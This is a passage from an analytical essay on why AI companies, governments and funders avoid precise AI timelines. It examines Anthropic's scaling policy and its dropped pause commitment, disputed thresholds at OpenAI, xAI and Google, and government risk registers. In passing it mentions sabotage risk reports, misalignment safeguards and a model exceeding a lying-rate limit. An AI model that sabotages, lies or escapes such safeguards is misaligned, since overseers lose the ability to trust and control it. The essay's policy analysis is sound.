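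The expert panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, but the public terms in OpenAI (2025) did not include a test for it to apply. The timing of its decision could have been worth billions of dollars. Suppose OpenAI had $50 billion in annual revenue and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. If the panel verified AGI a year earlier, OpenAI would save $10 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would indirectly recover about $2.7 billion of its loss, but it would still have good reason to contest the finding.

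In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

The difficulty of measuring AGI explains this change much better than competition from companies without the same duty, since the contract bound both sides. OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, tried a definition, a profit figure and a panel, then settled on calendar dates that neither could dispute. They also renegotiated much else in April, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, so the clause may partly have been a bargaining chip. Unlike central banks, which dropped dates because events had embarrassed them, the two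 companies chose dates because each could lose money if the other interpreted a vague event to its own advantage.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, paired capability thresholds with safeguards. A model able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above mostly for later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

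The policy had no dates, but it needed a short-range forecast because the safeguards had to be ready before a model became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, so a model should pass only if another model trained with six times as much effective compute would still be below the threshold. That would leave a margin of 6/4, or 1.5 times, when the next test was due.

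In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. In a note on its policy updates page, it wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions instead, which it thought posed minimal risk for the time being, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A revised policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

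Anthropic's buffer shows that the company still had to predict what its next model could do, even though an if-then commitment is meant to spare a company from arguing about timelines. Within about a year, Anthropic had stopped giving a number for that prediction.

The policy worked best in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Doubt was enough to trigger action, as it was under the Pressler Amendment, which stopped aid to Pakistan if nobody would sign the reassuring statement.

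The new safeguards included classifiers, filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky helped invent policies like Anthropic's in 2023 and joined the company in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into giving dangerous help without something like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, and a public commitment helped persuade busy people to take part.

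However, eight days before the security standard took effect, Anthropic had made it easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was the greater danger. Karnofsky says some people at the company had understood the standard to cover these insiders. He thinks protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

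The threshold for AI research proved harder to judge. One version, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out required more subjective judgements than the company liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

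Anthropic published a broader risk report the same month. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and gave three reasons for the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

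Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether they were. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

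Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had moved slowly and policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in safety. Finally, it thought one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

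Anthropic's leaders saw "a reasonable probability" that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves by then, unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or did something nearly as drastic. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky said he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

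A forecast thus helped end the commitment, though Karnofsky describes the forecast only vaguely. In 2023 the pause was a remote possibility. Once leaders expected to reach the thresholds within two years and knew the safeguards would take longer, they could see that the commitment might soon stop their business.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would do much good. He expected some competitors to treat it as an opportunity and the public, with the evidence so unclear, to think it was a false alarm. He had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal of these policies, and the group that first promoted them had suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. But he conceded that people could easily see Anthropic's policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

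He is not neutral, because he led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His account of the pressure is still fairly convincing, since admitting it gives outsiders a reason to distrust the company's earlier findings.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks the rewrite was predictable. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, even if the company was sincere. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong.

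Other critics objected that people had made career decisions because they believed the promise to pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but someone told that a company will stop under stated conditions would not expect it to remove those conditions as they came closer to being met. Anthropic is affected by the political climate it describes, but its leaders also help to shape opinion about what is possible. In November 2026 its chief executive still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development.

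An example with invented numbers shows how the three explanations fit together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100. Filters that cost 2 and prevent the whole loss are worth using at any risk above 2%, so the company can install them without settling whether the model is dangerous. A pause that costs 60 is worth it only if the risk is above 60%. The company would carry on at 30% and pause at 70%, so its decision would depend on which estimate it accepted. If rivals would cause 60 of the loss anyway, the pause would prevent only 40, which is less than it costs, so it would not be justified even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

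This suggests that uncertain measurement was not the main reason the commitment failed. Anthropic was just as unsure about biological weapons in May 2025, and it added the safeguards anyway because they were feasible. It withdrew the commitment when the next safeguards looked impossible to add without a pause, which its rivals would not join.

### Conditional delays and dated goals

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay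 as needed to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk.

Both promises depend on forecasts about other companies' models. Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close, especially given OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated researcher. The promise to delay while in the lead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

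Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but outsiders can see when the company misses one. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method that would match or beat all the participants in its public reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success and finished on 6 October. The goal specified an outcome, a deadline and a test, though Anthropic stated its confidence in words rather than as a number and judged the result itself.

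Anthropic has kept revising its threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI abilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In July 2026, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that AI doing much of the research would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic had wanted the threshold to mark the start of AI dramatically improving itself, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that version 3.4 was still the latest in early November.

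### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", so it can declare the threshold met before any model has crossed it. It did so in November 2026, in the documents for its first share sale. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions of the filing and notes that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

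Benchmark scores show only how fast research was going when a company built its existing models, so a finding based on expectations gives the company more time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

But this finding is based on a vague forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much they would speed up research, or when. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR had extensive access to the company's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score.

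The earlier figures had been very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported that AI research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version in November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

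No existing measure can reliably separate 1.97 from 2, and the task is not getting easier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure.

Under the policy that Anthropic abandoned in February, the November finding could have forced it to stop or slow development. Under the new policy, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development that other AI systems will check for threats, and get outside review of its risk reports. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty had less serious consequences. The November finding fits his prediction. But AI progress had also accelerated, and lawyers preparing a share sale had their own reasons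 to disclose it, so the change of policy may not have been decisive.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and other disputed thresholds

A company can also keep its threshold and argue that it doesn't apply. One example is in The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in case the coding model pursued goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later acknowledged in the same report that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

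OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model with high cybersecurity capability could also work independently over long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Two critics of the company, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

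OpenAI's answer could be true, since people do write rules badly. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether the model met it, and nobody outside had the power to settle the question before release. OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on an ability that it couldn't measure well. It left them out because it had not found the ability, whereas Anthropic had added safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out a danger involving biological weapons.

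A clear number doesn't prevent such disputes. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The score was plainly over the limit, and xAI avoided its own rule by narrowing what the rule covered.

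Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for new safety tests after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the underlying model. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the update safe. A week later Google released a new model with its own safety documents. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

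In these examples, companies exploited unclear wording even when the safeguard would have cost far less than a pause. The examples come from a watchdog that looks for violations, so they don't show how often companies keep their promises.

Legal force can also lead companies to write vaguer commitments. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it, instead of submitting its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. A company could sincerely want that and also prefer to be vague in a document that courts can enforce.

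### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Missing details like these are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for managing them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

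The researchers also estimated the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% and 10% on two criteria, while another scores 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would average 55%. For the real frameworks, the estimate was 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting methods that a competitor already used, which weakens the excuse that competition makes better commitments impossible. The remaining 48 points would require practices that none of the twelve had fully written down.

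Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or to specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development. Without such a limit, a company can call the risk of a catastrophe acceptable whether it estimates the chance at 2% or 10%.

The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and measure what companies write, not what they do. A company with a short document might still have excellent security, and a company can score well for a detailed promise that it withdraws soon afterwards. Anthropic's score, the highest of the twelve, was for a version of its policy that still contained the commitment to pause.

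## Why governments and funders may avoid AI timelines

AI companies often excuse loose commitments by pointing to their competitors. Governments and grant-makers don't sell AI models, so if they avoid giving timelines, they must have other reasons. A government that publishes a timeline may frighten people, have to pay for protective measures, provoke a rival state, expose a secret or be proved wrong. Grant-makers face few of these risks, and two large funders of AI safety work published their probabilities and offered prizes for arguments against those estimates.

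### What an official date could cost a government

The best evidence on public alarm comes from natural hazards. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey warned of a possible volcanic hazard near Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. No eruption followed, but the economists Richard Bernknopf, David Brookshire and Mark Thayer later found that official hazard notices had hurt investment and lowered what owners thought their homes were worth, though they had not reduced the number of visitors. The economists thought stating the probability of an eruption over time would have avoided some of the damage. An official AI date might similarly unsettle people who are choosing a career or taking out a mortgage, but this is only an analogy.

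The evidence that governments dislike paying for protection is stronger. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee concluded that the British government had "a strong disincentive to invest against possible risks". The committee cited research that put the average benefit of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that no minister for resilience would have the rank to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend more on "something that is not happening".

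The committee also blamed the Treasury's practice of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At the Treasury's long-standing rate of 3.5% a year, preventing a £100 million loss counts as £84 million if the loss is five years away and £36 million if it is 30 years away. Discounting is therefore a poor excuse for delay if dangerous AI is only five years away, so a minister who wants to postpone the spending is better off without an official date for its arrival.

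How much a government is willing to spend can also influence its forecasts. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Cambridge researcher Sam Hilton told the committee that officials had based Britain's worst-case influenza scenario on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". Yet some civil servants had told Hilton that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could be very clear about a concrete, imminent risk. An official who wants money for AI safeguards therefore has a reason to offer a date, even if the minister would rather not hear it.

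The fear that forecasts will provoke a rival is based mostly on argument rather than evidence, though the Cold War offers a parallel. In 1958 US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. American politicians used such forecasts to call for more US missiles, but by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. An official forecast that China will build AGI by 2029 could speed up American development in the same way. Withholding official forecasts does less to prevent this now that companies announce their own targets, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

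Publishing a date could also reveal what a government knows. If officials suddenly announced an 80% chance that AI would be able to disable power grids by June, a foreign developer might guess that they had seen the developer's test results. Britain has a similar problem with its public risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the register groups some of the most sensitive risks and gives only their average scores. A government can therefore protect some secrets and still publish a probability.

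Governments get blamed for numbers that prove wrong. Before COVID-19, Britain's register put the toll of an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths, and Hilton used that figure to show how badly officials had underestimated the danger. But he also praised them for publishing it, because much of his analysis would otherwise have been impossible. Leaving out the number doesn't guarantee that officials will escape blame. Days before an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, an official told the public that there was no danger. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, but an appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

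### Britain's two-year horizon

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise the British government because its National Security Risk Assessment, the internal document behind the public risk register, "excludes emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon".

This was a fair description a few years ago. Hilton told the Lords committee that in 2019 the government had cut the horizon from five years to two. But for the assessment they completed in 2022, officials looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for malicious acts, according to the Cabinet Office. In a debate in January 2023, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years". The UK Government's *A Guide to the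 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same two periods and explains that malicious threats can change much faster.

Assessing risks two years ahead still leaves too little time to build some safeguards. If terrorists will be able to use AI to make a weapon in mid-2030 and a defence takes three years to build, the work has to start in mid-2027. An assessment that looks only two years ahead would not cover the danger until mid-2028.

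The government handles AI itself separately from the register, which covers "acute" risks that need an emergency response. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, that does its damage over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. The security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department also has an AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The government therefore looks more than two years ahead on AI. But the acute-risk register publishes likelihoods for the risks it covers, and a sudden loss of control over AI is hard to fit into a category meant for slow, continuous problems.

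A general dislike of numbers can't explain the gap. The 2026 guide gives a 5–25% chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years. This is close to a precise forecast, although the band is wide, equivalent to about 1–5.6% a year. Anyone could still score a set of such estimates. If officials placed 20 unrelated risks in this band, we would expect between one and five of them to occur within five years.

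The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives more respectable reasons for not looking far ahead. It stops at 2025 because AI was progressing quickly, experts disagreed about how to measure it, and its uses were very broad. These are good reasons to be unsure, but officials can express that with a low confidence rating or a wide range for 2030. If they stop early, a minister who must start a five-year project has no estimate to use.

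### The American testing framework

The US government has withheld its rules for choosing which AI models to review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but would not publish it.

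Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. According to The Next Web, the US government has classified the benchmarks it uses to measure models' hacking ability and the threshold at which a model comes under review. Companies that knew the benchmarks could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hostile states could learn which abilities worry American officials most.

The framework itself isn't classified, but an official told reporters that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If officials take the phrase literally, a model covered in August could lose that status by December because newer models had surpassed it, even if it was still just as dangerous. Open models, which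 anyone can download, are exempt.

Even the companies in the room were essentially relying on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) published in September. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that other firms may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The administration had already told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while officials put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies, arguing that they have shared "almost no details" of how the framework works.

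The framework is for judging models that companies have already built, so none of this shows that the White House is hiding a precise AI timeline. But a secret threshold gives officials the same freedom that the Obama administration kept by not deciding whether there had been a coup in Egypt. They can review one model and leave a similar one alone, and outsiders can't show that they broke their own rule. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from precisely forecasting when AI will cross the threshold, because they don't know what would count as crossing it.

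### What officials have said about timing

Officials sometimes give dates for AI progress. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI was likely to approach human reasoning in 2026. When the Commission negotiated its current budget, it had expected this around 2050. It later cited statements by AI company leaders as the basis for her forecast. The forecast can't be scored, because nobody can say what would count as approaching human reasoning. Britain's AI minister was more guarded. In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, he said that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress", a statement that slow progress would not prove wrong (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

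Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has come much closer to a precise forecast. In May 2025 it said that AI would "almost certainly" further reduce the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and attackers' first use of it. On the British scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95–100%. The forecast covered two years, so by May 2027 anyone with good records of attacks should be able to check it, although different records might give different answers.

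An earlier assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, also looked two years ahead but assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI in that time. Analysts need such assumptions to keep a forecast manageable, but this one excluded the development that would matter most to a minister worried about AGI. The assessment would have been more useful if it had included the probability that the assumption would fail.

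Governments have also paid outside experts to look further ahead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They used new scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, to give policymakers more specific information than the first edition did. In the summary, though, they say that progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and give no probability for any of these outcomes. They also state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a minister can use the forecasts without having to defend them.

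The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, mostly publishes measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. A reader can work out that the length would increase eightfold in two years if the trend continued, but the measurement isn't an official forecast that it will, and it doesn't show when the tasks become long enough to threaten a hospital or a power grid.

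These examples suggest that governments are willing to forecast AI's effects on familiar problems over a year or two, but are much less willing to put a probability on AGI or a loss of control. Fear of having to act may explain part of this reluctance, but so may the lack of past cases and agreed tests. We can't tell from the public statements which matters more.

### How timelines change grants

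Private funders have a more direct use for a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, because an early date weakens the case for grants that take years to have an effect, such as those for training researchers or building institutions. How early the date must be to change a funding decision depends on how much good each grant would do.

Suppose a funder can pay for a one-year project or, for the same money, a five-year doctoral fellowship that would do three times as much good. Neither does any good if AGI arrives before it is finished. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is h, the fellowship is better when

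3(1 − h)⁵ > 1 − h

This holds as long as h is below about 24% a year. At that rate there is a 75% chance of AGI within five years, so the funder can be quite worried about AGI arriving early and still choose the fellowship. If the fellowship would do only 1.5 times as much good as the project, the cut-off falls to about 10%, or a 40% chance within five years. The example exaggerates the risk of slow grants, since students often do useful research before they graduate.

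### Two funders that published their numbers

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own AI probabilities. It gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer extinction or a similar catastrophe. It explained AGI by describing a world in which computer programs could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less.

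The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed these probabilities enough, and said the answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. One commenter on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* thought that a much higher estimate of the danger might lead the fund to spend almost exclusively on AI. But FTX collapsed that November and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether a winning essay would have changed the fund's spending.

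Even a large change in the date might have left some kinds of grant unchanged. A 20% chance over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 1.1% a year. Raising the 20-year chance to 45% would make the yearly chance about 3%, still far below either cut-off in the fellowship example. The change would probably have had more effect on how the fund divided its money between AI work and other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

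Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has published AI timelines since at least 2016. That year Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, argued that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the organisation made the risks of AI a major priority. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then one of its researchers, released a draft model with a median date for transformative AI of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

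In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest much like the Future Fund's, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. It also let readers see how much its own panel disagreed by publishing the range of the panel's answers, which ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second.

The 2016 decision is the best evidence that such forecasts affected funding, because Karnofsky cited the forecast as a reason for the new priority. The evidence that the contest affected funding is much weaker. Most of the six winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many people in the field believed, but Open Philanthropy stressed that its judges did not necessarily agree with them, and its spending on AI safety kept growing. ChatGPT had also come out by then, so the growth can't be credited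 to Cotra's earlier date either.

The case that funders prefer vagueness is weak. These two funders gave probabilities and dates, defined the event they were forecasting, and paid people to argue against their views. The burden K in the leader's inequality was small for them, because no law obliged them to act on the numbers and no voters could remove them. They were also unusual in having close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to put numbers on their beliefs. Most large foundations have published nothing comparable, but many may never have tried to estimate when AGI will arrive.

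### Whether forecasting grants changed decisions

A funder can willingly publish forecasts and still make little use of them. *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, which announced a separate forecasting programme, drew sceptical comments. In a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March.

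Coefficient Giving still makes and funds forecasts. It pays for some forecasting work through other funds, including its main AI fund, and its grant-makers often predict the results of their own grants and check those predictions later.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by someone who was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, is harsher. It estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and can't point to demonstrably better decisions. By contrast, charities that hand out mosquito nets can count lives saved, and hen welfare campaigners can count hens freed from cages. The writer thinks forecasting survives because it is fun and lets people feel useful when they make small changes to a market's probability, such as from 57% to 53%.

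The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and advice to US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. In one public example, participants in a forecasting tournament predicted that AI would soon do so well on most existing benchmarks that they would stop being informative. The prediction helped persuade Open Philanthropy to pay for harder benchmarks. The chief executive also argued that critics should compare forecasting with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure.

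The benchmark grant is an example of a forecast affecting a decision, but one example can't justify $100 million. To repay that sum, forecasts would have to make $10 billion of other spending 1% more effective, or $100 billion 0.1% more effective. A commenter who works on a platform for predicting research results could name organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year. But the commenter expected that the vast majority of interested organisations were "not going to do anything substantive" with forecasts.

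A forecast can change a decision for the worse. The institute's chief executive conceded that most forecasters had substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities. A funder who trusted those forecasters might have paid for too many slow projects. Another critic in the same discussion objected that people kept citing forecasting's influence without showing whether it had been good.

Confidentiality makes the dispute hard to settle. If an AI company changes its safeguards after seeing a private forecast, it benefits from a precise number without having to defend it in public. The funder who paid for the forecast can then point to few results from the grant.

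## When imprecision is the better choice

A bad forecast can do more harm than no forecast, so refusing to give a number isn't always evasive. People who refuse usually argue that the evidence can't support a number, that readers would trust it too much, that an early date would speed up the race to develop AI, or that a single date would commit decision-makers to one plan.

### Whether the evidence can support a number

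There are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate its odds, and skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to AI. If both premises are right, a minister learns no more from "30%" than from "I don't know". Many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked against what happened.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of superforecasters, the public, AI experts and AI company leaders, and with Todd's own earlier forecasts. The comparison covered benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete, company revenue and effects on the economy. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been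 fairly accurate.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, so his forecast would have a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

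These five misses may amount to little more than one mistake, because a forecaster who wrongly expected the faster progress since 2024 to fade would have been too low on every benchmark. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in a 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

Forecasts for a single year did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025; the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their forecast was about 13 points too low, but a forecast of no change from the starting score of 24.5% would have been 48 points too low. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, a hacking test, where they were 20 points too low.

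The record therefore supports the argument fairly well for unprecedented events decades away, and poorly for test scores a year ahead. Even for AGI, the best reply is that weak evidence calls for a wide range, which can still be enough to make a decision. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and the dates by which they thought it 90% likely ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. But their 10% dates all fell between January and June 2027, so a minister who buys protection against any risk above 10% would have almost the same deadline under each forecast.

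### Two groups, decades apart

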